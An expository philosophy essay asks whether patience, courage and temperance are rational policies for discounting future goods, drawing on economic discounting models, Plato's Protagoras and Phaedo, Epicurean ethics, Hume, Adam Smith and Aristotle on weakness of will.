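# Can patience, courage and other virtues be understood as rational policies for weighing the future against the present?

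## What does it mean to call a virtue a policy for weighing the future against the present?

Patience, courage and temperance are virtues, stable traits of character that make a person act, feel and judge well in some area of life. Philosophers have long noticed that all three involve putting up with something unpleasant now, or going without something pleasant, and doing better later because of it. Economists describe such choices using discounting, in which a good counts for less in a decision the further off it is, and a number sets how much less. Together, these ideas suggest that such virtues are rational policies for weighing the future against the present. Plato had a version of this proposal in the "art of measurement" that Socrates recommends in the *Protagoras*. People can mean at least three different things by the proposal, and whether it is right depends a good deal on which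 one they mean.

### Two everyday cases

In *Patience*, Christian Miller and Michael Furr (2025) retell the philosopher Joseph Kupfer's story about John, a teenager who assembles model aeroplanes from plastic kits. John has built several and knows how long glue takes to dry, but he starts on the tail before the front wings have set and ends up with a smeared aeroplane whose wings droop.

For courage, suppose a woman finds a lump in her neck. She dreads what a doctor may tell her, and each day she puts off the appointment spares her a frightening afternoon. If she has courage, she rings the clinic, and may gain early treatment some weeks or months later.

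In both cases an immediate feeling (John's eagerness to get on with the tail, the woman's fright) conflicts with a more important good that comes later.

Waiting well for one evening would not make John patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a deeply rooted disposition that shapes what a person notices, feels and wants as well as what the person does. If John waits for the glue to dry only because his mother has hidden the tail section, his waiting does not show patience.

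If John judged that evening that he had better wait, but started on the tail anyway, he acted intentionally against his own judgement of what was best. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia, from the Greek for lack of self-control. They mostly use "akrasia" for single acts and seldom for a general trait, according to the entry on weakness of will in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

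Now suppose he does the right thing and waits, but has to overcome a desire not to. This is continence. Aristotle and his followers think it is better to have desires that already agree with good judgement, so that there is little or nothing to overcome. When those desires are appetites, such as for food or drink, this state is called temperance. A temperate guest, for example, can leave the last of the pudding without having to resist it.

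Georg Henrik von Wright did not draw the line there. In the chapter *Virtue* of *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), he described the man of virtue as someone who has learnt to conquer a passion, and thought that a man with no susceptibility to pleasure could not be temperate. His temperate man may still be tempted, and so looks much like the merely continent guest. The difference between temperance and continence matters to anyone who hopes to define temperance by what a person chooses, because both guests choose the same thing.

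### Putting numbers on delay

The economist's basic tool is the discount factor, δ (delta), which is the weight a person gives now to a good that comes one period later. It is usually between 0 and 1. Craig Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2022), explains it with Homer, who loves doughnuts and will give up one today only in return for two tomorrow. A doughnut tomorrow is worth half a doughnut today to him, so his δ for a day is 0.5. If he has two doughnuts, eating both now is worth 2 to him, eating one each day is worth 1.5, and saving both for tomorrow is worth 1.

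Under exponential discounting, value falls by the same proportion for every further period of delay. A doughnut the day after tomorrow is therefore worth a quarter of one today, and the one after that an eighth. The value today of a whole course of events is then

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

where u₀ is how good things are for the person now (economists say "utility"), u₁ how good they are one period on, and so forth.

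Three periods, here three evenings, are enough to show what δ does. The values for John are arbitrary but plausible. If he presses on with the tail, he has a good time tonight and a botched aeroplane afterwards, so the evenings are worth 3, 1 and 1 to him. If he waits, tonight is dull, tomorrow is better and the third evening brings a finished aeroplane with straight wings, so they are worth 0, 3 and 5.

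- With δ = 0.9, pressing on is worth 3 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 4.71, and waiting is worth 0 + 2.7 + 4.05 = 6.75.
- With δ = 0.5, pressing on is worth 3 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.75, and waiting is worth 0 + 1.5 + 1.25 = 2.75.

The two lines differ only in the weight on later evenings, and the better option changes when δ passes about 0.65. A fear counts as a negative number in the same sum. If going to the clinic is worth −4 to the woman today, 0 next month and 10 the month after, then its total value to her is −4 + 10δ². That is 4.1 at a monthly δ of 0.9, so she goes, and −1.5 at 0.5, so she stays at home.

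Economists often use a discount rate ρ instead, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a higher rate means a lower factor. Homer's factor of 0.5 corresponds to a rate of 100% a day, and a factor of 0.9 corresponds to about 11%.

Economists intend δ to capture only delay. If tomorrow's cake may not be there, it deserves less weight today, but the reason is uncertainty, not delay. Callender recounts that the nineteenth-century economist W. S. Jevons already separated the value of an extra bit of a good, the likelihood of its arriving, and the weight it loses through delay alone. Caring less about a good only because it comes later is called pure time preference, and most people seem to have some. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) observes that people want good experiences sooner, and that it is surprisingly hard to explain why some ways of caring about time should be rational and others not.

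Psychologists and behavioural economists find that real people mostly do not discount exponentially. A formula they often use instead is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the size of the good, D the delay, V the value now, and k a number that fixes how steeply value falls. This is hyperbolic discounting. The table gives the value now of a good worth 100 on arrival, for one arbitrary δ and one arbitrary k.

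| Delay in days | Exponential (δ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 0.25) | Share of the hyperbolic value lost with one more day's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 17% |
| 2 | 81 | 67 | 14% |
| 5 | 59 | 44 | 10% |
| 10 | 35 | 29 | 7% |
| 20 | 12 | 17 | 4% |

In the exponential column, value falls by 10% with each further day of delay. The hyperbolic value falls fast at first and slowly later, so after twenty days it is the higher of the two. Someone who discounts hyperbolically can prefer a larger, later good from a distance, then choose a smaller, sooner one when it comes close. This switch is called preference reversal.

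An economist who calls someone patient means only that the person's δ is high. Consider two people in a slow queue to renew a car registration. One stays for two hours, swearing under his breath at the clerk. The other decides after ten minutes that the afternoon is worth more to her than the paperwork, wishes the clerk a good day and goes home. Other things being equal, the man who stayed made the more patient choice in the economist's sense, though few people standing next to him would call him patient. Miller and Furr build their account of the virtue around calmness when progress towards a goal is slower than one would like, and δ does not measure calm. So when an economist writes that patient people save more, the claim follows almost directly from the definition of "patient", but in ordinary use it is a claim about character that could be false.

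### Policies and single choices

A policy is a standing commitment or disposition that settles many choices at once. For example, a person with a policy of never lending money to relatives has already settled what to do when a cousin asks for a loan.

Some goods are hard to reach by single choices alone. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action V* gives the example of writing a novel. The work takes many hours, but the writer would not be irrational to do something else at any particular moment. So a writer can have a decent excuse each day and still never finish the novel. Tenenbaum thinks an ideally rational agent would simply put in enough hours, but human beings often need what he calls intermediate policies, which might be something like writing a page before breakfast.

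Philippa Foot, who helped revive the philosophy of the virtues in the twentieth century, made a related argument about justice. Being just can require great sacrifice, and an objector can always describe a difficult situation in which someone would benefit from cheating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), her early answer was that the objector considers the sacrifice involved in one just act in isolation and overlooks the value of the general disposition to be just. She argued that we should assess whether it is rational to have that disposition. She later changed her mind, partly because of such difficult situations.

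A virtue can hardly be a policy of performing some fixed type of act, though. Von Wright contrasted virtues with habits, in which the same act recurs, such as a nap after lunch or a whisky before bed. Killing a tiger and jumping into cold water can both be brave, but they have nothing visible in common. It is sometimes right for a brave man to retreat or for a temperate man to take another helping. So "always wait" and "never run away" would be poor descriptions of patience and courage.

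A policy for *weighing* avoids this trouble because it fixes how much later goods count without prescribing a particular act. Someone with a δ of 0.9 takes 10 today over 11 tomorrow, because 11 tomorrow counts as 9.9. The same person would wait for 12 tomorrow, which counts as 10.8. The person's conduct varies with the situation but the disposition behind it stays the same, which is roughly how von Wright thought of a trait of character.

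The economist's discount factor δ differs from anything a moralist would call a policy. Yuengert (2018), in *The Problem of Virtue in Economics*, points out that mainstream economic models take preferences as given, so the people in them neither choose their preferences nor reflect on them. Virtues in Aristotle's sense are habits that people can acquire and lose, and so can reason about acquiring. Calling a virtue a policy for weighing the future against the present therefore assumes that the weights can change, through upbringing or effort. Some economists make this assumption. Bhatt, Ogaki and Yaguchi (2017), in *Introducing Virtue Ethics into Normative Economics for Models with Endogenous Preferences*, model a life in three periods (childhood, work and retirement). In their model, the more a parent lavishes on a child, the lower the child's later δ, which means that spoiled children become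 less patient.

### The argument in steps

Von Wright's chapter supplies most of the material for an argument that patience, courage and temperance are policies of this kind. Set out in order, it goes like this:

1. People need these virtues when a pleasure, fear or irritation of the moment opposes a more important good.
2. That good usually lies later.
3. People who fail in such situations typically give the near thing more weight than it deserves.
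4. A stable disposition that corrects this error is rational to have.
5. So the virtue is such a disposition.

Step 1 specifies which virtues the argument covers. Von Wright remarked that choosing a dish from a menu normally takes no virtue, but deciding whether to have another helping may. He held that in such cases a passion competes with the person's insight into what is good and bad, and that each of these virtues corresponds to a particular passion, as courage does to fear and temperance to the lust for pleasure. He was not at all sure that justice, piety or obedience fit this pattern, and the argument should not include them. It best fits what philosophers sometimes call structural or executive virtues, which consist in how a person manages aims and impulses, whatever the aims are, so even a burglar can have courage. Eugene Chislenko regards this part of virtue ethics as underexplored,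 and mentions the view that willpower is one aspect of courage and patience.

The timing in step 2 comes almost directly from von Wright. He says the courageous man accepts something unpleasant or even painful to avoid a greater evil in the future, and the temperate man gives up an immediate pleasure for a similar reason. But the sentence still needs the word "usually", as his example of a dinner shows. Another helping may give the eater indigestion, which is a conflict between now and later. It may also leave someone else without a second helping, which is a conflict between two people at the same moment. Von Wright says the eater needs temperance for the first problem and consideration for the second. Discounting applies only to the first.

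Step 3 goes further than von Wright did. He wrote that passion *obscures* practical judgement, so that people make choices they later regret and would not have made had they seen the situation clearly. Passion can do this in different ways. Fear can paralyse someone or make him run in panic, and it is not obvious that a paralysed man has weighed anything. For the argument to work, passion must obscure judgement in one specific way, by making people give too much weight to what is near. This is where the economist's mathematics becomes relevant. The argument must then also treat weakness of will as a mistake about near and distant goods.

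On step 4, von Wright held that the virtues are good because they protect people from harm, and that people's rational ground for wanting them is their awareness of that harm. He concluded that conquering a passion is a "pseudo-virtue" when yielding to it does no harm. By the same reasoning, if people did not overweight the near future, patience would have nothing to correct. Whether they do overweight it depends on what the right weight is, which economists and philosophers dispute. On the usual view in economics, as Callender describes it, people can be criticised for inconsistent preferences but not for a high discount rate in itself. On that view, Homer makes no mistake in halving the value of everything with each day of delay. Bhatt and colleagues hold that a person has a duty to value the future self exactly as much as the present one, and by that standard Homer discounts far too steeply.

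### Three strengths of the conclusion

The "is" in step 5 can bear a weak reading or a very strong one, and different evidence would count against each.

On the *descriptive claim*, people who have these virtues act as if they weighed the future properly, whether or not they do any weighing. The woman who rings the clinic may think only "I can't go on like this", and the claim is still true of her if her choices, taken together, match those of somebody with sensible weights. The claim would be refuted if people who are brave or patient by every ordinary test still regularly favoured nearer goods more than they should. Finding such people requires a standard of proper weighing that does not come from watching the virtuous. If proper weights are whatever weights virtuous people have, no observation could count against the claim, and it would not be worth making.

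The *justifying claim* is that proper weighing makes a virtue rational to have. On this view, courage is worth having because, over a life, it secures later goods that acting from fear would have lost. This could be true even if the virtue consists in something else, just as exercise may be worth doing for the sake of health but consists in running and lifting things. Patterns of conduct would not settle whether the claim is true, because it is about why the virtue is worth having. A counterexample would be a virtue that a person has good reason to keep even though no later good, properly weighed, makes up for what they lose by it. Foot's tight corner is an attempt at such a counterexample for justice, and a brave act that the agent does not expect to survive might be one for courage.

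On the *identity claim*, the virtue is nothing more than the weighing. Bhatt and colleagues come close to this for patience. They define perfect patience as a discount factor (δ) of exactly one and measure a person's shortfall as (δ − 1)², so a δ of 0.9 gives a shortfall of 0.01 and a δ of 0.5 gives 0.25. But they add that a child who has the virtue is pleased with the duty to value her future self as much as her present self, and they locate the virtue in her preferences, not in what she does. How much she saves still depends on the interest rate.

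The identity claim is the easiest of the three to refute. If it is true, the descriptive claim is also true, and whatever makes good weighing rational makes the virtue rational too, but neither of the two weaker claims implies the identity claim. One clear case of two people who give the future the same weight, only one of whom has the virtue, would refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example in its discussion of honesty: someone who deals honestly merely because honesty is the best policy does not yet count as an honest person. For the virtues in the argument, the obvious candidates are the John who waits with itching fingers and the John who goes cheerfully off to supper. A defender of the identity claim can reply that the two Johns weigh the future differently, because the tail counts for more than it should for the first John while the itch lasts.

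## Who has held that virtue is a matter of measuring near against distant goods?

In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924 translation), Socrates comes very close to identifying virtue with weighing near goods against distant ones. He argues that courage and temperance are knowledge, specifically skill at weighing pleasures and pains, both near and distant. Few later philosophers went so far. The Epicureans held only that such weighing makes the virtues worth having, and Plato's own *Phaedo* (1914 translation) contains a scornful passage about people who are brave because of such a calculation.

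### The argument of the *Protagoras*

Protagoras is a sophist, a paid teacher, who claims to teach virtue. He thinks virtue has five parts (wisdom, temperance, courage, justice and holiness) and that courage is unlike the others, since many people are unjust, dissolute and ignorant yet very brave. Socrates tries to show, through a long discussion of food, drink and sex, that no such people exist.

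Socrates says most people think a man can know what is best and still not do it. In their view, pleasure, pain or fear drags his knowledge about like a slave, and when he takes a drink he knows will harm him, they say he was "overcome by pleasure". Socrates thinks this common description of akrasia is absurd.

Socrates begins by asking why anyone calls such pleasures bad. People object to the disease and poverty that come later, not to the enjoyment itself. Similarly, they call physical training, military service and cautery good, although these hurt, because they later bring health, wealth or the rescue of a city. When asked why health and wealth are good, Socrates' imagined crowd can think of nothing except the pleasure they lead to and the pain they take away. So a pleasure is bad only when it prevents a greater pleasure or brings a pain larger than itself. Protagoras had thought it safer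 to say that some pleasant things are not good, but he agrees that the crowd has no other answer.

Socrates then argues that if "pleasant" and "good" are two names for one thing, "he did wrong knowingly because pleasure overcame him" becomes "he did what was bad, knowing it was bad, because the good overcame him". Everyone agrees that the man made a mistake, so the good must be smaller than the evil. Say the evening's drinking brings 5 units of good and the next day brings 8 of evil. To say that pleasure overcame him is then to say that he accepted 8 units of evil for 5 of good, knowing that 8 is more than 5. Socrates expects people to laugh at this, though Obdrzalek (2023) notes in *Evaluative Illusion in Plato's Protagoras* that interpreters still disagree about exactly what is ridiculous.

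Socrates considers the objection that immediate pleasure is very different from later pleasure, and replies that they differ only in amount. A practised weigher puts everything in the scales, near and remote, and goes by the total. This is temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a good within a life is not in itself a reason to care more or less about it. Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls later defended it too. In economists' notation, Socrates sets the discount factor δ at 1. The woman with the lump in her neck, for whom the clinic visit is worth −4 today and 10 in two months, should therefore value it at 6 and go.

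Socrates compares mistakes in weighing near against distant pleasures to errors of sight, since things of the same size look larger close up than far off. If our happiness depended on picking large things and avoiding small ones, he says, going by appearances would keep us changing our minds and regretting our choices. An art of measurement would save us by showing us the true sizes, so that appearances no longer swayed us. He argues that happiness in fact depends on choosing the greater pleasure, near or far, so we need a similar art for pleasures. The man who drinks too much does so out of ignorance, because he lacks this art, and Socrates tells the crowd that they ought to be paying the sophists, who claim to cure such ignorance.

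Plato's comparison with sight fits hyperbolic discounting more closely than he could have known. The apparent height of an object is roughly its real height divided by its distance. Suppose a 10-metre tower stands 30 metres behind a 4-metre wall. From 100 metres in front of the wall, the tower looks nearly twice as tall as the wall (10/130 against 4/100). From 10 metres, the wall looks taller (4/10 against 10/40). The order changes at 20 metres. The hyperbolic formula, A/(1 + kD), has almost the same shape and produces preference reversal for the same reason. Exponential discounting cannot produce it, because each passing day raises the value of both goods by the same proportion, so their order never changes. We would expect a hyperbolic discounter to show the wavering and regret that Socrates describes.

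Socrates then applies this to courage. He defines fear as the expectation of evil. Nobody willingly chooses what he thinks bad over something better, so neither the brave nor the cowardly go towards what they believe to be dreadful. Yet brave men go to war and cowards refuse. Protagoras grants that going to war is honourable and therefore good, and he has already agreed that good things are pleasant. So the coward must be turning down something better and more pleasant, which he could do only from ignorance. Socrates concludes that cowardice is ignorance of what is and is not dreadful, and that courage is knowledge of it. Protagoras stops agreeing at this point and tells Socrates to finish the argument himself.

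Protagoras has reason to be sulky, because Socrates never explains what the art of measurement consists in and says they can look into that some other time. Aristotle also thought Socrates' premise that nobody acts against his own judgement was plainly at odds with the facts.

### Why near pleasures should look larger

An object close to the eye takes up more of the visual field, which partly explains why it looks big. The equivalent for pleasures is harder to identify, since neither the near pleasure nor the distant one exists yet at the moment of choice. Obdrzalek illustrates this difficulty with the marshmallow experiments that Walter Mischel and other psychologists ran around 1970. Children aged three to five could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait fifteen minutes and get two. About a third held out. On Socrates' account, a child who gave in must have believed that one marshmallow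 now would give more pleasure than two in fifteen minutes. That would be an odd belief, and children who hid their heads in their arms and pounded the floor with their feet did not seem to hold it.

On the traditional interpretation, Socrates simply takes it as a fact that people miscalculate in this way. Several recent scholars propose that non-rational desire causes the mistake, because people crave what is close and the craving makes it look bigger. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith imagine a diner who, just after an enormous meal, refuses a chocolate tart for the sake of his health but eats it a little later. They argue that an appetite must have changed his estimate, since he has learnt nothing new about tarts or health.

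Obdrzalek answers that he *has* learnt something new, namely that he is no longer full and would now enjoy the tart. She also points out that bringing in desire replaces one puzzle with two: why people crave near pleasures more than distant ones, and why craving something now should make them expect to enjoy it more. Another difficulty is that if strong appetites can survive the measuring art, nothing guarantees that knowledge will win. If something else has to weaken them first, that other thing deserves the credit for saving our lives.

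Obdrzalek suggests, speculatively, that people picture near pleasures in more detail, enjoy the picture, and use that enjoyment to judge how much they will like the real thing. She cites an experiment by Karim Kassam, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, who asked people how happy $20 would make them if they received it today, and how happy it would make them on various later dates if they received it then. People expected the later money to please them less on the day it came, and 43% of the effect appeared with a delay of only 24 hours. So at least some short-sighted choices involve a wrong forecast and not just a preference for having things sooner. This is good evidence for Socrates, but it does not show that forecasts explain all impatience, and Obdrzalek acknowledges Derek Parfit's argument that vividness cannot explain all of it.

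Damien Storey, in *Sex, Wealth, and Courage*, thinks that most people don't measure near goods against distant ones at all, rather than measuring them badly. They can see at once why a drink is worth having. They also believe that health and wealth are good, but they have never asked themselves why, so they have no common scale for comparing health with the drink. Their choice often depends on whatever grabs their attention. A soldier who sees a sword coming at him vividly imagines what it will do to his body, but doesn't imagine disgrace as vividly. He runs, and is ashamed once the sword is out of sight.

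Obdrzalek objects that Socrates describes the art as a study of excess, deficiency and equality, which sounds like comparing amounts. He also introduces the illusion only after the crowd has accepted that pleasure is the one good, and so has a common scale. Her reading of the passage seems the better one. But Storey has noticed an assumption in any model of discounting, that u₀, u₁ and u₂ must be in the same units before δ can be applied. If the woman with the lump has no idea how to compare a frightening afternoon with years of health, her problem is the lack of a common unit rather than a low δ.

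In *Planning for Pleasure*, O'Reilly (2019) attributes errors in weighing near against distant goods to time rather than to anything peculiar to pleasure. She argues that people care about every part of their lives but judge from the present, so they must identify with their future selves to an exaggerated degree for their judgements to match what they value.

If craving causes bad choices, knowing the true sizes of goods may not be enough, and a virtuous person would also need trained appetites. Sermamoglou-Soulmaidi (2025), in *The Power of Knowledge in Plato's Protagoras (352a8-358e6)*, defends Socrates. She thinks it at least plausible that someone who knows what is good, however near or distant, will act on that knowledge despite a strong desire to do otherwise. This is easier to believe of someone who has mastered the art of measuring than of someone who has only been told the answer,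 and Socrates does distinguish knowledge from passing opinion.

### Is the brave soldier paid later?

In the closing argument, Socrates reasons that going to war is honourable, therefore good, therefore pleasant. He mentions no later reward, though it would have been natural to treat war as he treated cautery, as something painful now that brings a benefit later. Storey takes this seriously and reads brave action as itself pleasant, in a way that people who know only the pleasures of food, drink and sex fail to notice. Socrates applies the word "pleasant" to going to war, which may well mean dying. A brave man who dies has therefore still chosen the more pleasant course, even if running away would have given him many more years of good meals.

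One difficulty for this reading is that Socrates earlier grouped military service with cautery, and the crowd agreed that it was good because it later brought safety, power and wealth. Storey can reply that Socrates was then drawing out what ordinary people already thought, while the argument about courage corrects them. That is possible, and it explains why Socrates picks the virtue with the least obvious connection to bodily pleasure. But it also means that the argument stops being about near and distant goods when it reaches courage. The coward goes wrong because the wounds are easier to picture than the value of acting well, even though both may come on the same day.

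### Fears traded like coins

In the *Phaedo*, Socrates is about to be executed and explains to his friends why a philosopher does not mind dying. He says that other people count death among the great evils. When they face it bravely, it is because they fear something worse, so they are brave through fear, which he calls absurd. Likewise, they are temperate through a kind of self-indulgence, because they give up some pleasures for fear of losing others that they want more.

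Socrates suspects that exchanging pleasures for pleasures and fears for fears, the greater for the less, "as if they were coins", is the wrong way to gain virtue. He says that wisdom is the only true coin, and that virtue gained through such exchanges without wisdom is a "painted imitation" and fit for slaves.

A soldier may keep his place in the line because he dreads captivity more than the spears. He weighs the two correctly and does what a brave man would do. He satisfies the descriptive claim and may also satisfy the justifying one. Socrates still denies that he is brave, and Aristotle later said something similar about soldiers who stand firm for fear of punishment.

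The two dialogues seem to conflict, because in the *Protagoras* a good life depends on this sort of weighing. Many scholars think Socrates only borrows the equation of pleasure with the good from the crowd, which would ease the conflict. But it would be hard to treat his whole account of error as borrowed. Obdrzalek points out that Socrates makes nearly the same claim about near and distant pleasures in the later *Philebus*, where he gives no sign of adopting someone else's view, and that his case for courage as wisdom depends on this claim.

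Another way to reconcile the art of measurement with the *Phaedo*, stressing the words "without wisdom", helps only a little. The art of measurement is a kind of knowledge, so perhaps Socrates is not mocking people who trade pleasures and fears expertly. But in the *Phaedo*, wisdom is the thing for which one should give up everything else, and true virtue goes with it whether pleasures and fears "are added or taken away". That can't be true of a skill that consists of adding up pleasures and fears.

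Storey's reading removes more of the conflict. If the brave man finds honourable action good in itself, he is not enduring one fear to escape another. But he still ranks honour and wounds on a single scale of pleasure, which Socrates rejects in prison. The dialogues are hard to reconcile unless the art measures goodness and "pleasure" was only the crowd's name for it. Whichever it measures, wisdom is what makes courage a virtue. But if it measures goodness, the art looks much less like anything an economist could write down.

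### Cyrenaics and Epicureans

Aristippus of Cyrene, another follower of Socrates, also thought that pleasure was the good, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion about time. He and his school, the Cyrenaics, held that pleasure is a smooth motion and pain a rough one, and that such motions die away. O'Reilly discusses two ancient reports of his advice. According to Athenaeus, Aristippus thought that pleasure exists only in the individual moment, and he cared nothing for remembered or expected pleasures. According to Aelian, he told people to attend to the present day, and to the part of it in which they were acting, because the past is gone and the future is uncertain.

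Some scholars, including Terence Irwin, take this to be a rejection of prudence altogether. On their reading, there is no lasting self whose future could matter, so concern for the future rests on an illusion. The discounted sum then includes only the present term, u₀, and John should start on the tail of his aeroplane.

O'Reilly thinks the Cyrenaics were more moderate. They recommended exercise and wealth as means to pleasure, and they defined happiness as the sum of particular pleasures, including past and future ones. On her reading they identified with their future selves well enough, but cared less about future pleasures because nobody can feel them yet and they may never come. The second reason is about uncertainty, so a Cyrenaic of this kind may have little pure time preference and instead be very doubtful about the future.

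The Cyrenaics expose a gap in what Socrates told the crowd. Even if pleasure is the good, it does not follow that next year's pleasure counts for as much as today's. The whole art of measurement depends on this equal weighting, which Socrates asserted and the crowd had no answer to.

Epicurus, who founded his school in Athens about a century after the death of Socrates, held that we have to judge pleasures and pains by measuring them against one another. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, preserved by Diogenes Laertius in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation), he writes that all pleasure is good, but that we pass over many pleasures when a greater annoyance would follow, and accept long pains when they bring a greater pleasure. He also writes, almost as if replying to Aristippus, that the future is "neither wholly ours nor wholly not ours", so we should neither count on it nor despair of it.

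By pleasure, Epicurus chiefly meant freedom from pain in the body and trouble in the mind, and he thought that someone used to bread and water loses little by passing up a banquet. He thought mental pains were worse than bodily ones, because the flesh suffers only in the present, while the mind also suffers over the past and the future. He called the skill of measuring near goods against distant ones "prudence", and he held that all the other virtues spring from it.

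The fullest defence of this view of the virtues comes from Cicero, in *De Finibus Book I* (1931 translation), a dialogue of the first century BC in which a Roman, Torquatus, speaks for Epicurus. Torquatus says that most people cannot stick to their resolutions once a pleasure is in view, and that for something small and unnecessary they bring on illness, ruin, disgrace or a court case. Temperate people avoid this, and temperance is desirable "because it procures greater pleasures", not because it renounces any. He wavers on the cause of intemperance. He says that people must abide by their judgements as well as judge rightly, which sounds like ordinary akrasia, but he adds that the intemperate fail to foresee the results, which sounds like Socrates.

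His case for courage depends less on the future. Fear of death ruins a person's calm every day. Someone who believes that death is unconsciousness, and that severe pain is short and long pain mild, is rid of that fear now. Courage also prevents later disasters, such as betraying one's friends under pressure, but much of its benefit is immediate.

The Epicureans justified the virtues entirely by the pleasure they bring. Diogenes Laertius reports that they held we choose the virtues for the sake of pleasure, as we take medicine for the sake of health.

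Cicero, who speaks in his own voice as the critic, tests the view on Torquatus' ancestors. He asks what pleasure one of them was after when he tore a necklace from an enemy in single combat, and later when he had his own son beheaded. Torquatus replies that his ancestor fought in front of the army and won honour and esteem, the best guarantees of a secure life. He adds that the execution tightened discipline in a dangerous war, and so protected the citizens on whose safety the ancestor's own depended.

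This could explain why a man might do such things, but it is a weak defence of his courage, because it turns him into the trader whom Socrates mocked, who risks a sword because he fears insecurity more. It offers no defence at all of the courage of a soldier who expects to be killed.

Cicero had already answered an Epicurean who could say that brave acts are simply delightful to the brave. He says that many people like Epicurus because they imagine he taught this, but if right conduct is pleasant in itself, whatever the body feels, then virtue is desirable for its own sake and Epicurus's theory fails. The objection also bears on Storey's Socrates. Either courage is worth its pains because of something that comes afterwards, or it is worth them because it is honourable, in which case the talk of pleasure adds little.

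### Hume and Smith

David Hume described the same problem but did not treat it as a kind of ignorance. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he says that no human quality causes more fatal errors than preferring what is present to what is distant. When he thinks about an action a year away, he always resolves to choose the greater good, whether it will come sooner or later than the lesser one. As the time approaches, he feels a new inclination towards the present good, which makes it hard to keep his resolution. This pattern is called preference reversal, and more than two centuries later psychologists found it in pigeons choosing between amounts of grain.

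In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes strength of mind as the virtue that enables people to resist present ease or pleasure and pursue more distant profit and enjoyment. He says that everyone wants to be happy, and that one great reason few people manage it is that they lack this quality. The strong-minded man sticks to his general resolutions despite pleasure or the threat of pain, so the trait covers much of both temperance and courage.

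Yet Hume denies that reason is what resists temptation. Strength of mind is the victory of calm passions over violent ones, and people call the calm ones "reason" only because they cause so little disturbance. In the *Treatise* he says it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one knows to be one's own lesser good to the greater. This explains how the child in the marshmallow test can know that two are better and still want the one in front of him. But it also means that Hume cannot tell someone who steadily prefers the present that he has made a mistake. Hume can only warn him of the repentance and misery to come, and someone with a low enough δ will give them little weight.

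In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Hume's friend Adam Smith judged feelings by whether an impartial spectator, an imagined observer who is well informed and has no stake in the matter, could share them. This spectator does not feel our hunger or tiredness, so a pleasure we will have in a week or a year interests him as much as one we could have this minute. He therefore finds it absurd when we sacrifice the future to the present. When we resist the present pleasure, he approves, and he also admires us because he knows how few people can do it. For Smith, prudence combines an understanding of remote consequences with the self-command to act on it.

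Smith also uses the comparison with sight. He writes that from his desk, a vast landscape of woods and mountains seems no bigger than the little window through which he sees it. He can judge the true proportions only by imagining himself at a place about equally far from the mountains and the room. He uses the example for weighing one's own interests against a stranger's, but he treats time similarly. In a passage on the prudent man that he added for the 1790 edition, the spectator sees a person's present and likely future situations at nearly the same distance. The word "nearly" is new and would allow a δ slightly below 1, though Smith does not explain it.

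For Smith, the virtuous person judges his conduct by what somebody outside his situation could go along with, rather than by adding up his own pleasures. Smith therefore criticized Epicurus, who in his opinion reduced all the virtues to prudence because philosophers like to explain everything from as few principles as possible. Smith thought that mere prudence, which means looking after one's health, fortune and reputation carefully, earns only a "cold esteem".

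He also doubted that calculation alone changes a person much. When people hold back a passion only because they foresee bad consequences, he says, the passion often stays in them at full strength. Somebody who controls his anger out of fear has usually just put off his revenge until it is safer. A man who sees that no impartial person could share his anger behaves no better on the evening of the quarrel, but he may actually calm down.

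## Is weakness of will a mistake about near and distant goods?

Weakness of will is sometimes a mistake about near and distant goods. People who act against their own judgement often do so because a pleasure is close or something unpleasant is about to start, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie has built a theory of temptation on that pattern. But people can also overvalue a near pleasure without acting against their judgement, or act against their judgement for some other reason.

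The philosopher Michael Bratman's 1979 example of Sam, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), is a good test case. Sam is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine, although he needs to get up early tomorrow with a clear head. A friend assumes that he thought it best to drink. Sam answers that he is not so stupid: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Socrates would have to deny that Sam really thinks it best to abstain.

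### Knowledge that is not in use

Aristotle rejected Socrates' denial of akrasia, or weakness of will, but he conceded a good deal to Socrates in his own explanation of it in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He distinguishes having knowledge from using it. He would find it extraordinary if someone did wrong while using the knowledge that it was wrong, but not if the person had that knowledge without using it.

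In Aristotle's example, a man accepts a general rule against tasting sweet things. He also believes that everything sweet is pleasant, sees that the thing in front of him is sweet, and has an appetite for it. The appetite moves his limbs, and he eats. To follow the rule, he would have to think of this particular cake as something it forbids, and he either lacks that thought or isn't using it. Aristotle compares his condition to sleep, madness or drunkenness, since anger and sexual desire visibly alter the body. The man may still say all the right things, but a drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, and a beginner can repeat phrases from a subject he does not yet understand. So Aristotle would not take Sam's fine words as strong evidence that Sam grasps what he is saying.

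J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher of the 1950s, thought that Plato and Aristotle had taught everyone to confuse giving in to temptation with losing control. He describes an ice-cream pudding at a college dinner, cut into one segment for each person. He is tempted to take two segments and does so, without snatching or wolfing them. Donald Davidson quotes the passage with approval in *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), the paper from which most later discussion starts. Austin does not resemble a sleeper or a madman when he takes the pudding, and Sam, though he is certainly drinking, seems to follow his friend's argument well.

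In Aristotle's explanation, the man with the cake fails to apply a rule to what is in front of him, and weighing its taste against his later health plays little part. Time becomes relevant when Aristotle compares him with the intemperate man, who thinks he should always pursue the present pleasure. The akratic man pursues it too, but does not think he should. Aristotle adds that the intemperate man stands by his choices and has no regrets, which makes him incurable, while the akratic man is sorry afterwards. He compares vice to a continuous illness such as dropsy or consumption, and akrasia to epilepsy, which comes in fits.

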